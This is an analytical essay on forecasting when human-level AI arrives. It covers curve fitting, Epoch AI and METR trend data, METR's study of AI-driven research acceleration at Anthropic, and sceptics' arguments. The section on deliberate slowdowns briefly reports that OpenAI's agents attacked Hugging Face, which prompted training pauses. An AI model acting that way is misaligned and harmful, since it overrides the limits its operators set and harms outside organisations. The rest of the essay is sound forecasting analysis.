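Even perfect measurements of the past leave a choice of curve. Suppose some ability starts at 1 and has doubled every year for six years. An exponential curve continues the doubling. An S-curve with a ceiling of 1,000 looks almost the same at first:

ability after t years = 1,000 × 2ᵗ / (999 + 2ᵗ)

A third curve is faster than exponential. Its first doubling takes 1.1 years, and each later doubling takes 4% less time than the one before.

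| Year | S-curve | Exponential | Faster than exponential |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 1 | 1 | 1 |
| 2 | 4.0 | 4 | 3.6 |
| 4 | 15.8 | 16 | 14.4 |
| 6 (today) | 60 | 64 | 65 |
| 8 | 204 | 256 | 343 |
| 10 | 506 | 1,024 | 2,150 |
| 12 | 804 | 4,096 | 16,900 |

Up to year 6, the curves differ by at most about an eighth. METR's range for Claude Opus 4.6 ran from 5.3 to 66 hours, and measurements this imprecise couldn't be used to distinguish the curves. By year 12, the highest curve is 21 times the lowest.

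Every exponential probably does turn out to be an S-curve, which is a common objection to early dates, but this matters only if the ceiling is low. If human-level AI corresponds to 500 in the example, the S-curve gets there in year 10, only a year after the exponential, but if it corresponds to 2,000, the S-curve never gets there. The ceiling can't be located from the data, because raising it to 10,000 changes the value in year 6 only from 60 to 64. A sceptic therefore needs a separate reason, such as a shortage of electricity, to think that progress will level off below human level.

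Epoch AI compared eight kinds of curve by fitting each to early data and checking how well it predicted the performance of later models. On the ECI, METR's horizons and a mathematics index, the best predictions came from two straight lines, one for reasoning models and one for the rest. The line for reasoning models started higher and rose two to three times as fast. Epoch AI used the logarithm of METR's horizons, so a straight line there means exponential growth. Several accelerating curves predicted nearly as well, and Epoch AI could not determine a precise growth rate. None of the eight kinds of curve levels off towards a ceiling, so the comparison did not test the S-curve.

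A fourth measure, WeirdML, showed no acceleration. It is a set of unusual machine-learning problems on which models get five attempts and no outside tools. Progress may not have accelerated because developers haven't aimed their reinforcement learning at such conditions, but Epoch AI had only about a year of data from before reasoning models to compare with.

People who prefer the faster-than-exponential curve for time horizons have another argument besides the AI Futures Project's point about infinite horizons. Todd explains that once an AI can plan and correct its own errors well enough for tasks of several weeks, it should also manage tasks of several months. A reader of Todd's post replied that people don't work like this, since a junior programmer who can finish a feature in a few weeks can't automatically direct a project that lasts years.

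Todd wrote in the spring of 2026, when Claude Mythos Preview seemed to show six months of progress in two on Anthropic's version of the index. He thought the most likely explanations were chance, Anthropic catching up with its rivals, or an unusually large increase in training compute that the company couldn't repeat. He predicted that if the acceleration was real, the model's 80% horizon would be around six hours. The measured figure was about three hours. That was still three times the figure he gave for Claude Opus 4.6, released two months earlier, so the result doesn't settle whether the acceleration was real. For now, the straight line on METR's logarithmic chart is a sensible central forecast, with some probability on both of the other curves.

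### The break of 2024

The trend has already changed once, in April 2024, when progress on the ECI sped up from about 8 points a year to about 15, according to Epoch AI's *Frontier AI capabilities accelerated*. Epoch AI's *AI capabilities progress has sped up* reports a similar change in METR's time horizon, which began growing 40% faster in October 2024.

The effect on forecasts was large. GPT-4 Turbo scored about 128 in April 2024. A forecaster who added 8 points a year would have predicted 147 for September 2026. OpenAI's o3 reached that score in April 2025, 17 months early, and by September 2026 the best score was 19 points above the forecast.

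Neither the earlier scores nor the supply of chips would have revealed the break in advance. The scores showed no sign of a coming bend, and the supply of new chips was growing more slowly just as the models began to improve faster. Epoch AI estimates that quarterly additions of AI computing power were growing about sixfold a year in 2023 and only about 2.5-fold a year from 2024.

The research literature held better clues. According to *AI in 2030*, many researchers had predicted that AI would need better ways to use extra computing power while answering. In September 2024, OpenAI's o1 chart showed that reinforcement learning provided one. Companies were still spending little on it, so they could increase that spending many times over at small cost. This is Ord's argument in reverse, and it would have justified forecasting faster progress within days of the chart's publication. It doesn't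 fully explain the ECI's break, which comes five months before the first reasoning models. Either something else contributed, or the estimated date is a few months off.

In March 2025 Todd expected four sources of progress, including reinforcement learning and longer thinking, to last until 2028. Even so, his forecasts were too slow, because he didn't know whether the new, faster pace would last. The first scores left this unclear. On Epoch AI's figures, o1 scored nearly 143 in December 2024, when the old trend implied 133. That could have been a single jump of about a year's progress, after which the old pace would resume. Only after several more models was it clear that the trend had also become steeper.

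A similar surprise followed in mathematics. In September 2025, *AI in 2030* listed proving a substantial new theorem among the tasks that scaling had so far improved little. By May 2026 an OpenAI model had disproved the unit distance conjecture. Forecasters can't extrapolate an ability that hasn't begun to improve, which is why Epoch AI says computing trends can't show when general intelligence will arrive.

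Sarma and colleagues recommend monitoring several indicators, updated far more often than once a year, to detect sudden changes as well as extend trends. Forecasters would then notice a break in a trend sooner. The monitoring wouldn't predict the next break, which could be a slowdown, so a forecast for 2030 should have a wider range than the scatter around today's trend line suggests.

### Deliberate slowdowns

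Companies and governments can also slow AI on purpose, and it is hard to predict from past progress whether they will. *AI in 2030* lists tight regulation and a loss of investor confidence among the most credible reasons AI might depart from the trend.

Some companies slowed their AI training in 2026. OpenAI paused part of its reinforcement learning for two weeks after its agents attacked the AI company Hugging Face in July, and it held back its largest planned run until 28 August, as it explained in *Path to Astra*. Anthropic wrote in August that it had paused its higher-risk training environments for several weeks. In September the Associated Press reported that OpenAI had paused training of its latest models and would resume only when it was confident of additional safeguards. That month Dario Amodei's essay *We Must Pace the Frontier* called for the industry to coordinate its speed, and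 Sam Altman of OpenAI agreed. But President Trump vowed never to "stifle" AI.

The effect on dates depends on the kind of slowdown. The same seven doublings, at four months each, take 28 months. A two-week pause would add at most two weeks. A six-month halt would raise the total to 34 months. If a treaty halved the pace of progress after the first year, the total would be 44 months, and the delay would keep growing for as long as the treaty lasted.

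METR and Epoch AI plot models by release date, so if companies stop releasing their best systems, the public charts will show a slowdown that hasn't happened inside the companies. Reuters reported in September that OpenAI had shelved the public release of GPT-6.1 Astra, which already existed.

Lifland and colleagues made their November forecast after these pauses and still made it conditional on no substantial deliberate slowdown. The condition is reasonable, since a forecaster may know much more about the technology than about politics. But if a long slowdown happens, nobody will be able to score the forecast. Sarma and colleagues would like forecasters to say how their dates change under different policies. A forecaster could give one probability of human-level AI by 2030 if training continues freely, another if governments cap the largest runs, and a third that governments impose the cap.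 Anyone who disagreed with the forecast could then tell whether they disagreed about AI or about what governments will do.

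## Is AI already speeding up its own development?

On 5 November 2026, METR estimated that Anthropic was improving its models about twice as fast as it had before October 2025, and that most of the extra speed came from its researchers' use of AI. Good and Bostrom had expected AI to start speeding up its own development once machines could design AI about as well as people. If this has already begun, trend lines fitted to earlier years give dates that are too late. But the faster pace has lasted only a year, and Anthropic has kept most of the evidence about its cause secret.

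### Eleven weeks at Anthropic

METR worked on the study from 12 August to 29 October 2026. The team amounted to about two and a half full-time people, according to Bot Mutiny's *METR Estimates Anthropic Is Improving Its Models About Twice as Fast* (2026), an unsigned news post. METR took no payment, but Anthropic let it use Anthropic's models for free, mostly to analyse the data.

The blogger thezvi, in *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027*, quotes METR's list of what it could see, which included test scores for internal models, measurements of computing power and algorithmic efficiency, staff numbers, spending on AI agents, and internal surveys. METR also interviewed about 15 employees. In a few cases, Anthropic withheld information it considered too sensitive.

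Some of the scores came from three models that Anthropic had not released, code-named Model 2, Model 3 and Model 4. The Indian Express' *How is Anthropic using AI to speed up its own development?* reports that Anthropic finished training them between July and October. Outsiders who plot only released models can't see the most recent part of the trend.

In return for giving METR access, Anthropic could remove any non-public information from the published version of METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026). METR submitted about 100 pages, and says that Anthropic redacted "a majority of the evidence we found most informative". Much of that evidence had several plausible interpretations, and researchers at both organisations were unsure how to combine it. METR admits that the public has to rely on its judgement more than is ideal.

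### How much faster?

METR's main measurement uses AECI, Anthropic's version of the Epoch Capabilities Index. Since October 2025, the scores of Anthropic's models have risen 1.9 times as fast as before (95% confidence interval 1.5 to 2.8). The new trend rises 29 points a year on a copy of METR's graph posted on LessWrong in *dprkay's Shortform* (dprkay, 2026). This implies that the old trend rose about 15 points a year, which is also the pace Epoch AI found for the best models from all companies since 2024.

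Overall, METR judges that Anthropic now improves its models about twice as fast on well-specified tasks as it did between March 2024 and October 2025, though it wouldn't be surprised if the true figure were closer to 1.3 or 3 times. Most of the project's staff held this view, but Chan and Huamani's Associated Press article, *Anthropic is rapidly accelerating AI development amid slowdown calls*, mentions some disagreement within the team.

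METR's estimate of a 1.9 speed-up depends on which models it includes. Anthropic had reported 1.7 when it released Haiku 5.5, and METR's figure is higher because it added newer, unreleased models, according to Infobae's *Anthropic no ha puesto freno a la IA* (2026). thezvi concedes that, with released models alone, someone could argue that progress jumped once, when Claude Mythos appeared, and otherwise kept the same pace. The unreleased models make that reading much harder to defend. But dprkay found that the data also fit a jump at Mythos followed by growth 1.63 times as fast as before, so part of the 1.9 may be a one-time gain.

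*AI Is Speeding Up the Teams Building AI* (Lorica, 2026) points out that METR's estimate ranges from 1.1 to 2.9 depending on the method of analysis, and falls from 1.9 to 1.4 when METR includes other developers' models. According to Bot Mutiny, METR gives two possible explanations for the lower figure. The index may have understated how good Anthropic's earlier models were, which would make 1.9 too high, or Anthropic may tune its models to benchmarks less than its rivals do.

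According to METR's summary, which uncutnews.ch's *Die Entwicklung der KI schreitet immer schneller voran* reproduces in German, the estimate could also be too high because AECI concentrates on tasks that are easy to check, or because Anthropic made unusually slow progress from 2023 to 2025. It could also be too low because some growth rates have risen again recently, and because AECI has sometimes understated growth in the models' practical effects.

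### Other explanations for the speed-up

METR is confident that a steeper increase in training computation didn't cause Anthropic's speedup. It guesses that AI accounts for perhaps 80% of the current acceleration, though it thinks other causes played a large part in late 2025. Anthropic redacted METR's reasons for the 80% estimate.

In the 80,000 Hours podcast episode *Is Anthropic on the cusp of RSI?*, Rodriguez says some obvious alternative explanations seem inadequate, because hiring, new data or a research breakthrough might have started the acceleration but can't explain why it has lasted.

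OpenAI's recent history suggests that a breakthrough can have a lasting effect on a company's pace. nostalgebraist (2024) points out in *nostalgebraist's Shortform*, a LessWrong thread that the writer still adds to, that the industry's acceleration in 2024 was an acceleration at OpenAI, which introduced reasoning models first. OpenAI's pace roughly doubled and stayed at the higher level. Nobody credited coding agents with that, since they weren't good enough at the time. Anthropic's pace also roughly doubled, but not until late 2025. Anthropic may simply have got the same benefit from large-scale reinforcement learning a year later.

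The public record is consistent with this, as the best ECI scores across all companies have risen no faster since August 2025 than before. Naam also thinks much of Anthropic's acceleration came from catching up with its rivals. He cites the economists Alex Imas and Luis Garicano, who found that faster growth in spending and other inputs appears to explain much of the acceleration, though their analysis does not show how much came from AI.

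METR saw internal evidence that none of these critics could see. It acknowledges that other causes mattered in late 2025, so nostalgebraist's explanation of how the acceleration started could still be right. But outsiders can't check the claim that AI has since become the main cause, and the published scores don't support it more than they support a late benefit from reinforcement learning. New data could distinguish the two explanations. If Anthropic made a single improvement in its methods, its scores should keep rising by at most about 29 points a year. If its models are speeding up the research, and each better model speeds it up more, that rate should keep increasing.

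### From twice the progress to ten times the labour

Cotra (2026), in *AI is dramatically accelerating AI research right now*, works out how much faster Anthropic's researchers must be working if METR is right about both the speed and the cause. She works for METR but took no part in the study and hasn't seen the unredacted version.

1. **Algorithms.** AI systems improve through more computing power and better algorithms. Computing power isn't growing faster than before, so algorithms must supply all the extra progress. If they supplied half of the old pace, they must now improve three times as fast for the total to double. If they supplied two-thirds, they must improve 2.5 times as fast. Cotra allows for uncertainty and uses two to three times.
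2. **Labour.** Researchers need computing power to test their ideas. If labour and experiments matter equally, and the supply of experiments doesn't change, research output rises with the square root of labour. Output that is two to three times as high therefore takes four to nine times as much labour.
3. **Harder discoveries.** Faster progress uses up the easy ideas sooner. After several months, researchers need an even larger boost to keep up the same pace, perhaps tenfold.

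This tenfold boost is like every researcher doing ten days of work each day. Hiring ten times as many people would achieve less, because large teams are hard to coordinate.

The second step assumes that σ, which measures how easily labour can replace computing power, equals 1. With a σ of 0.5, even unlimited labour couldn't triple research output without more experiments. If AI assistance has doubled Anthropic's pace, computing power has so far been a weaker bottleneck than the pessimistic estimates of σ implied.

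In informal Slack polls in October, Anthropic's staff estimated that the company's best internal model made them about 12 times as productive, a figure similar to Cotra's. According to The Indian Express, this was double their estimate for Claude Mythos 5 a few months earlier.

METR regards the polls as very weak evidence. People answered them with little effort, and Infobae also reports METR's warning that a gain for individuals isn't the same as a gain for the whole company. That May, METR (2026) had similarly criticized an earlier Anthropic staff survey for its small sample and the way it framed the questions. The developers in METR's first trial were wrong even about whether AI was making them faster. The close match between 10 and 12 adds little support to either figure, since Cotra herself considers much higher and much lower values plausible.

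### What Anthropic says

Anthropic's Responsible Scaling Policy, the company's safety rules, defines a threshold for dramatic acceleration. Anthropic reaches it when AI progress is, or the company expects it to be, twice as fast as the best sustained rate before AI contributed much to research, and AI is a plausible cause. The company has committed to specific measures by that point, including better protection against theft of its models.

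In its public risk report of August 2026, Anthropic reported a considerable speed-up from AI, "but not yet by a factor of 2". Brinsa (2026) writes in *Twice as Fast, Mostly Redacted*, an article on a consulting firm's site, that Anthropic was less certain in the private version. Its central estimate there was just below two. Anthropic thought this estimate was more likely to be too high than too low, but considered a true figure above two plausible. METR calculated a factor of 1.97 from one of the indicators in the private report.

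METR's *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026) agrees with Anthropic that the models it had in mid-July posed a low risk of catastrophe, but METR thinks those models had plausibly already crossed the threshold. KSL's *Anthropic rapidly accelerating AI development amid slowdown calls, research group says* quotes METR's conclusion that the public version "overall understates the level of acceleration that was occurring". By early November, Anthropic was telling prospective investors in its stock-market listing filing that it "may imminently meet" the threshold. Cotra reads METR's findings as showing that Anthropic has already met it.

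Sam McCandlish, a co-founder of Anthropic, responded on the day METR published, in a statement printed in ETV Bharat's *Anthropic Is Rapidly Accelerating AI Development Amid Slowdown Calls* (2026). He wrote that many of METR's conclusions matched his own, that AI was speeding up the company's research, and that it was hard to say by exactly how much. He promised a report with Anthropic's own analysis in the following weeks.

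McCandlish also defended the redactions, writing that the details were commercially sensitive and could show other companies how to go faster, which would make the dangers worse. Naam calls it irresponsible for a company to announce that AI may soon double its pace of progress while withholding the best evidence, especially since OpenAI has published much more detailed data. thezvi would have liked fewer redactions and wants Congress to obtain the full version. McCandlish's worry about rivals is reasonable, but the 80% deserves less weight than a published calculation. Readers also can't easily correct for Anthropic's motives, which may conflict. A company about to sell shares might benefit from reports of rapid progress, but crossing its own threshold brings burdensome obligations.

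In a September 2026 post on measuring the pace of AI development, Anthropic reported that Claude "leads" 26% of the company's AI research work under human supervision, up from less than 1% in February. Anthropic used its own models to make these ratings. METR learned at Anthropic that most of the speed-up still comes from AI that assists people, though there were signs that fully autonomous work would soon matter more.

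thezvi quotes an extrapolation of these data by Benjamin Todd, in which Claude leads the company's research by mid-2027 and may have almost fully automated it by the end of that year. The result depends on the choice of curve. If the share was 1% in February and 26% in August, a straight line through the two points reaches 90% around the end of 2027, and an S-curve reaches it early that year.

### How the AI Futures Project got to 2027

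Lifland and colleagues based their November forecasts largely on METR's study. They first had to separate the part of the acceleration that comes from AI, which they put at 1.7. Simple arithmetic gives about the same number. At twice the old pace, the extra progress equals one old pace, and 80% of that is 0.8, so AI alone would raise the pace to 1.8. If the causes multiply each other's effects instead, AI's part is 2^0.8, or about 1.74. Starting from the AECI figure of 1.9 gives slightly less:

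| Total speed-up | AI's part if effects add | AI's part if effects multiply |
|---|---|---|
| 1.3 (low end of METR's judgement) | 1.24 | 1.23 |
| 1.4 (with other developers' models) | 1.32 | 1.31 |
| 1.9 (AECI) | 1.72 | 1.67 |
| 2 (METR's overall judgement) | 1.80 | 1.74 |
| 3 (high end) | 2.60 | 2.41 |

The total matters far more than the choice between adding and multiplying. The table also keeps the 80% fixed, although METR is very unsure of it.

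An AI-attributable speed-up of 1.7 is five months ahead of the "AI 2027" scenario. In August, the group's own model gave less than a 4% chance that AI would be speeding up progress by 1.7 or more in November, even with Daniel Kokotajlo's settings, which were the most aggressive.

When a model gives a result such a low probability, the model or the measurement may be wrong. Suppose METR was ten times as likely to report a figure like this if the true speed-up was at least 1.7 as if it was smaller. Somebody who had fully trusted the model, and so started from 4%, should then put the probability of a speed-up of at least 1.7 at about 29%. Lifland and colleagues raised their probability much further, partly because they had other evidence and partly because they concluded that their model was mistaken. They describe their analysis of where it went wrong as highly preliminary.

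They then estimated when a Superhuman AI Researcher (SAR) would arrive, using several methods:

| Method | SAR arrives | Main assumption |
|---|---|---|
| Research taste, in a straight line | July or September 2027 | The recent pace continues but doesn't increase further |
| Staff estimates of how much AI multiplies their labour | Mid-2028 | The estimates are accurate and keep growing exponentially |
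| Anthropic's automation levels | Late 2027 | The shares of automated work keep changing as they have recently |
| Speed-up gained per ECI point | December 2027 | Staff estimates are accurate |
| Speed-up gained per ECI point | July 2027 | There was no meaningful automation a year ago |
| Tom Davidson's simple model | Some time in 2027 | Better software alone is enough for an intelligence explosion |
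| AI Futures Model, matched to a speed-up of 1.7 | February 2027 | The model's structure is right, and automation speeds progress up further |

The latest date, mid-2028, could be too early or too late. Staff may exaggerate how much AI helps them, which would make it too early, but the authors also suspect that assuming exponential growth is too cautious, which would make it too late. The straight-line projection for research taste doesn't use the staff estimates and leaves out any further acceleration, yet it still gives 2027. The authors treat this result as evidence that the recent pace alone is enough for an early date.

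February 2027 is the least convincing date in the table. The group got it by running its old model many times and keeping only the runs that reached a speed-up of 1.7 by November 2026. With Kokotajlo's settings, fewer than 4% of runs did. The date therefore comes from unusual runs of a model that its makers now think was wrong. When the group also required a speed-up of 1.2 in May 2026, the predicted dates moved later.

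These methods agree fairly well, but much of the agreement comes from shared data. Most depend on Anthropic's scores, its staff's estimates or its automation figures, all from the past year or so. If Anthropic's faster progress was mostly a late benefit from reinforcement learning, several of the dates would be too early.

### Forecasting from one fast year

If time horizons double every four months, they take 28 months to grow from 16 hours to a working year, which is seven doublings. If progress on time horizons speeds up by the same factor as AECI, that falls to 20 months at the lower factor of 1.4 and to under 15 months at 1.9. This autumn Faisal reported a doubling time of roughly 3.6 months, which doesn't yet show a speedup of either size, but that figure describes public models rather than those inside Anthropic.

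Whether the faster pace lasts depends on whether AI keeps adding to researchers' productivity. Suppose that human research effort doubles every year, and that software doubles in efficiency each time cumulative research doubles (an r of 1). Without AI, software doubles once a year. Now compare an AI that makes researchers ten times as productive overnight but never gets more useful with one whose contribution starts from nothing and multiplies their productivity by ten every year:

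| Year | Doublings with a single tenfold boost | Doublings if the boost keeps growing |
|---|---|---|
| First | 3.5 | 2.4 |
| Second | 1.5 | 4.1 |
| Third | 1.2 | 4.3 |

The single boost looks more dramatic after one year, but its effect soon fades. Although the example leaves out limits on experiments, it shows why one fast year can't establish a new long-term trend.

Cotra expects the boost to grow because better models will automate more of the research. She writes that if the acceleration compounds, a naive extrapolation leads to superintelligence within a year. In an analysis that Anthropic redacted, METR found no significant bottleneck in algorithms, data or computing power that would stop progress over the next 12 months. But METR isn't confident in this finding, because its view of the bottlenecks changed several times during the study.

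Cunningham and colleagues calculated in September 2026 that the feedback loop was not yet self-sustaining. In a self-sustaining loop, progress would keep up its pace without people choosing the problems or a growing supply of chips. METR's findings don't contradict their result, because AI can double the pace of research while progress still depends on both.

After METR's study, it looks unlikely that Anthropic is still progressing at its 2024 and 2025 pace. But a forecast that extends the new pace to 2028 relies on about a year of scores from a single company. The reasonable response is to move some probability towards 2027 and 2028 while keeping a good deal on later dates. Scores from Anthropic's next few models will help to show which pace holds. By October 2027, their AECI scores would rise by about 15 points at the old pace and about 29 at the new one, and should rise by more than that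 if the feedback is growing stronger.

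## Do the failings of present systems show that human-level AI is far off?

Many people who expect human-level AI to take decades start from something that present systems can't do. Their argument runs like this:

1. Present AI systems can't do X.
2. Human-level AI would have to do X.
3. So human-level AI is decades away.

The third statement can be false even if the first two are true, because they give no information about how long X will take. Someone arguing for a late date also needs a reason to think X will still be missing in twenty or thirty years.

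*Unsolved research problems on the road to AGI* (Bouchard, 2025) lists six problems that it says researchers must solve before AGI: hierarchical planning (breaking a large goal into smaller ones), continual learning, learning from video, data efficiency, generalization and reliability. It claims that language models have made no progress on any of them. At least for reliability, that claim hasn't held up. On METR's tests, the best 80% time horizon grew from 25 minutes in August 2025 to about three hours the following spring.

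### The first-step fallacy

The philosopher Hubert Dreyfus thought AI researchers kept mistaking small successes for progress towards the real goal. He called this the first-step fallacy, a term he took from the logician Yehoshua Bar-Hillel. Mitchell (2021), in *Why AI is Harder Than We Think*, quotes Dreyfus's description of researchers who believe they are "inching along a continuum at the end of which is AI". Dreyfus's brother Stuart, an engineer, compared this to claiming that the first monkey to climb a tree was making progress towards landing on the moon.

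Melanie Mitchell, a computer scientist at the Santa Fe Institute, applied the point to modern systems. People had greeted the chess computer Deep Blue, IBM's Watson and GPT-3 as first steps to general AI. She argued that such systems often learn shortcuts, statistical patterns that give the right answer on a test for the wrong reason, and then make strange errors when the situation changes. She thinks they lack common sense.

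This is a good objection to careless extrapolation, but it doesn't support a late date. If we can't infer the distance to human-level AI from past progress, we can't infer from it that the distance is long. Mitchell was careful to say that researchers still disagreed about whether larger networks and more data would be enough or something more fundamental was missing.

Her paper also describes an idea more useful for forecasting, Moravec's paradox, named after Hans Moravec, whose estimate of the brain's power Bostrom used in 1998. Machines tend to master tasks that people find hard long before tasks that people find easy, such as clearing a table. Seeing, walking and handling objects feel easy to us because these abilities evolved over hundreds of millions of years and we use them without noticing how, whereas chess and algebra are recent and feel hard.

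Dreyfus himself gave an example of this kind when he suggested, according to Papert's *The Artificial Intelligence of Hubert L. Dreyfus* (1968), that an arm controlled by a digital computer couldn't be expected to move fast enough to play ping-pong. Papert, an AI researcher at MIT, thought this absurd. In 2024 Google DeepMind presented a robot that played table tennis at the level of a human amateur. Dreyfus was wrong to think the obstacle was one of principle, but anyone who concluded from the robots of 1967 that good play was decades away would have been right.

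### LeCun, Karpathy and the AAAI survey

Yann LeCun, who helped invent the neural networks used for recognising images, thinks the industry is on the wrong path. In a lecture reported by Brown University (2026), he said an intelligent machine needs a world model, which predicts the results of the machine's actions. The machine could then plan by comparing the predicted results of different actions. Developers would have to train such models on video, audio and other noisy data instead of large amounts of text. In French Tech Journal's *LeCun at RAISE* (2026), he calls language models "completely useless, essentially" for signals from cameras and industrial sensors, and says this is why nobody has built a domestic robot or a car that can drive itself everywhere.

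In *AI for the Real World*, LeCun tells Gamble that today's models are useful but won't lead to human-level intelligence. He has a stake in the answer, since his company, AMI Labs, has raised over $1 billion to build the alternative, though his argument at least includes a mechanism. His forecast is about a method. If he is right about language models, the date depends on how long world models take, and quick success with them could bring human-level AI early.

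Andrej Karpathy, a co-founder of OpenAI, said in October 2025 that AI agents were "cognitively lacking" and that fixing them would take about a decade, according to Fortune (2025). He said they weren't intelligent enough, handled images and sound poorly, couldn't use a computer properly and couldn't remember what someone had told them. By "agent" he meant something like an employee or an intern, as Willison (2025) points out in *Andrej Karpathy — AGI is still a decade away*, whereas many programmers use the word for much simpler tools.

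Karpathy based the decade on intuition and about fifteen years of watching predictions. The blogger thezvi objected in *On Dwarkesh Patel's Podcast With Andrej Karpathy* that many of the problems looked solvable quickly if companies put in the work. One of them, computer use, was mostly solved by the end of 2025, when the best system did almost as well as people on OSWorld's computer tasks. Karpathy is a sceptic by Silicon Valley's standards, but a decade from 2025 is 2035, seven years earlier than the 2042 date for HLMI in AI Impacts' December 2024 survey.

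The most quoted evidence for doubt comes from a survey by the Association for the Advancement of Artificial Intelligence (AAAI). The Decoder's *Most AI researchers are skeptical about language models achieving AGI* reports that 76% of respondents thought it "unlikely" or "very unlikely" that scaling up current approaches would produce AGI. According to the association's own report, AAAI (2025), 475 people took part. Of these, 67% worked mainly in academia and 19% in corporate research, and about a fifth were students. Respondents could choose which topics to answer, so the 76% may be a share of a smaller group than 475. Slightly over 55% answered the questions on reasoning, and 31% answered those on robots and other AI with a body.

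Of those who answered the question on reasoning, 61.8% thought at least half of the techniques for human-level reasoning would have to come from symbolic methods, which use explicit rules and logic. These people clearly expected new ideas or a return to old ones.

But researchers can think AGI needs a new idea and still expect it soon. In the Cybernews poll of October 2026, slightly over half of the researchers said AGI needed a fundamental breakthrough, while 66% said AGI already existed or would within five years, so at least 16% must have held both views. A new method can also make a difference quickly. In 2024, reinforcement learning took language models from slow progress to fast.

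### Why a stupid machine might be close

If a village idiot and Einstein are as close in ability as Bostrom suggested, a machine could look very stupid shortly before it passed both.

This argument wrongly puts all ability on one scale. Present systems can solve research problems in mathematics that would defeat almost everyone, yet no robot can do the housework of an ordinary ten-year-old. A commenter on Yudkowsky's essay, discussed below, argued that if human-level AI needs abilities A, B and C, then by the time developers achieve C, they will have been improving A for years, and it will be far beyond human level. Human-level AI then arrives only when the last ability does, so brilliant results in mathematics can't make up for a failing elsewhere. This helps the sceptic if the missing ability really will be slow to arrive, so it matters a great deal which failing the sceptic chooses.

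### No fire alarm

In *There's No Fire Alarm for Artificial General Intelligence*, Yudkowsky (2017) argued that experts can't tell from their own difficulties whether AGI is near. When researchers call it decades away, he wrote, they usually mean that they don't know how to build it, that their present work is very hard, or that they see every day how stupid their systems are. All of this would be true fifty years before AGI, and he thought it would still be true two years before it.

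How hard a problem is with present tools is a poor guide to when AI will solve it, partly because the tools improve. He roughly estimated that in 2017 one graduate student could do in a week anything the whole field could do with neural networks five years earlier. He also argued that the arrival date depends on the leading project, and that most experts don't know what its members know. Researchers could be confident that AGI is decades off only if they knew which pieces were missing and how hard each one was to find, and they rarely know that until they have found them all.

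He supported this with history, and his cases are weaker than they look:

- **The Wright brothers.** In 1901 Wilbur Wright told his brother that people wouldn't fly for fifty years, and they flew in 1903. The remark comes from Wilbur's own recollection in a speech of 1908. He had made it after a disappointing season with gliders. That autumn the brothers built a wind tunnel, discovered that the published figures they had relied on were wrong, and measured their own.
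- **Enrico Fermi.** In 1939 he was 90% confident that uranium couldn't sustain a chain reaction, and he achieved one in December 1942. In the usual account, he had called a chain reaction a remote possibility and, when a colleague pressed him, said that he meant ten per cent. A forecaster who gives something a 10% chance should see it happen one time in ten. Yudkowsky also recalls a later forecast by Fermi of fifty years, but admits that he didn't keep the source.
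- **Ernest Rutherford.** In 1933 he called the idea of getting useful power from atoms "moonshine". Yudkowsky writes that he meant fission, but nobody discovered fission until the end of 1938. Rutherford was talking about bombarding atoms with particles, as he did in his laboratory, and that method never did become a source of power.

Rutherford's speech annoyed the physicist Leo Szilard, who soon thought of a better way. If an atom hit by one neutron released two, the reaction could spread by itself. Szilard had found the right mechanism nine years before Fermi's reactor, but he couldn't have given a date. He spent years testing the wrong elements and had almost given up on his patent in December 1938, the same month that chemists in Berlin split uranium.

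Yudkowsky clearly chose these cases because the experts were wrong. Mitchell also chose her cases for their outcome, but hers are predictions that proved too optimistic. In 1961 Claude Shannon, the founder of information theory, confidently expected something close to the robots of science fiction within 10 or 15 years, and in 2019 Elon Musk promised over a million fully self-driving cars within a year. Neither list can show how often experts who see no way forward turn out to be close to success, which is what a forecaster needs to know.

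Experts' not seeing how to build AGI is only weak evidence that it is far off if they probably wouldn't see how even when it was near. Suppose we give AGI a 20% chance of arriving within five years, and then learn that most experts can't see how to build it. Suppose also that this would be true 90% of the time when AGI was more than five years away. If it would be true 80% of the time when AGI was nearer than that, our estimate should fall only to 18%. If it would be true just 30% of the time when AGI was nearer, our estimate should fall to 8%.

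Yudkowsky conceded that people were also saying "fifty years" when the event really was fifty years away. His argument supports a wide range of dates rather than an early date, since he thought nobody could predict such events confidently more than a year or two ahead. The argument also fits 2026 less well than 2017, because the inventors in two of his cases were pessimistic, whereas staff at the leading AI companies now expect success sooner than almost anyone else.

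### How many things are missing?

Another commenter on the essay compared the wait to rolling a twenty-sided die until it shows a one. The expected wait is always twenty more rolls, even just before the roll that shows a one. So someone who says "about twenty years" every year until the breakthrough may not have made a mistake.

The comparison also shows when a list of failings does imply a long wait. Give each missing idea a 5% chance of turning up each year, and let researchers look for all of them at once:

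| Independent ideas still missing | Chance of finding all within 5 years | Even odds of finding all within |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 23% | 14 years |
| 2 | 5% | 24 years |
| 6 | 0.01% | 43 years |

"Decades" would be the right answer if Bouchard's six problems were separate and each was this hard, but probably not if one new training method solved four of them together. The 5% figure is invented, and it would rise if AI began doing much of the research.

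### Failings that people named in advance

A fairer test starts with failings that people picked before knowing how long they would last. Yudkowsky describes asking a panel of famous AI researchers at a conference to name the least impressive thing they were very confident AI couldn't do within two years. After a silence, he got two answers: a robot putting away the dishes without breaking them, and a score of 80% or 90% on Winograd schemas. These are sentences such as "The trophy doesn't fit in the suitcase because it's too big", in which a reader needs common sense to know what "it" refers to.

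Both forecasts were correct for the two years they covered. But language models reached about 90% on the schemas in 2019, roughly a year after the deadline, while LeCun could still say in 2026 that there were no domestic robots. In 2017 both tasks looked like tests of common sense, and nothing about the failures themselves showed which one would last.

Designers of hard benchmarks also choose in advance which failings to test. FrontierMath Tier 4 consists of research-level mathematics problems. ARC-AGI-2 consists of puzzles in which the solver works out a rule from a few coloured grids, and ARC-AGI-3 of small games without instructions, all of which people can solve. The first row below comes from QbitAI's *The last high wall of AI mathematics has fallen!* (2026). The second comes from announcements by Google and by ARC Prize, which runs the ARC tests. The third comes from ARC Prize's *OpenAI's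 GPT-6 Astra on ARC-AGI-3* (2026) and its paper on the test.

| Benchmark | Best score at launch | Later score | Time between |
|---|---|---|---|
| FrontierMath Tier 4 | about 5% (July 2025) | 97.6% (September 2026) | 14 months |
| ARC-AGI-2 | single digits (March 2025) | 77.1% (February 2026) | 11 months |
| ARC-AGI-3 | 0.5% (March 2026) | 62.7% (September 2026) | 6 months |

The two FrontierMath scores come from different sets of problems. Epoch AI found errors in 42% of all FrontierMath problems and replaced the original 50 in Tier 4 with a corrected set of 43. This change can't explain much of the rise. Even if 21 of the original 50 were faulty and the best model's two or three successes were all on sound problems, its launch score on the 29 sound problems would have been only about 10%.

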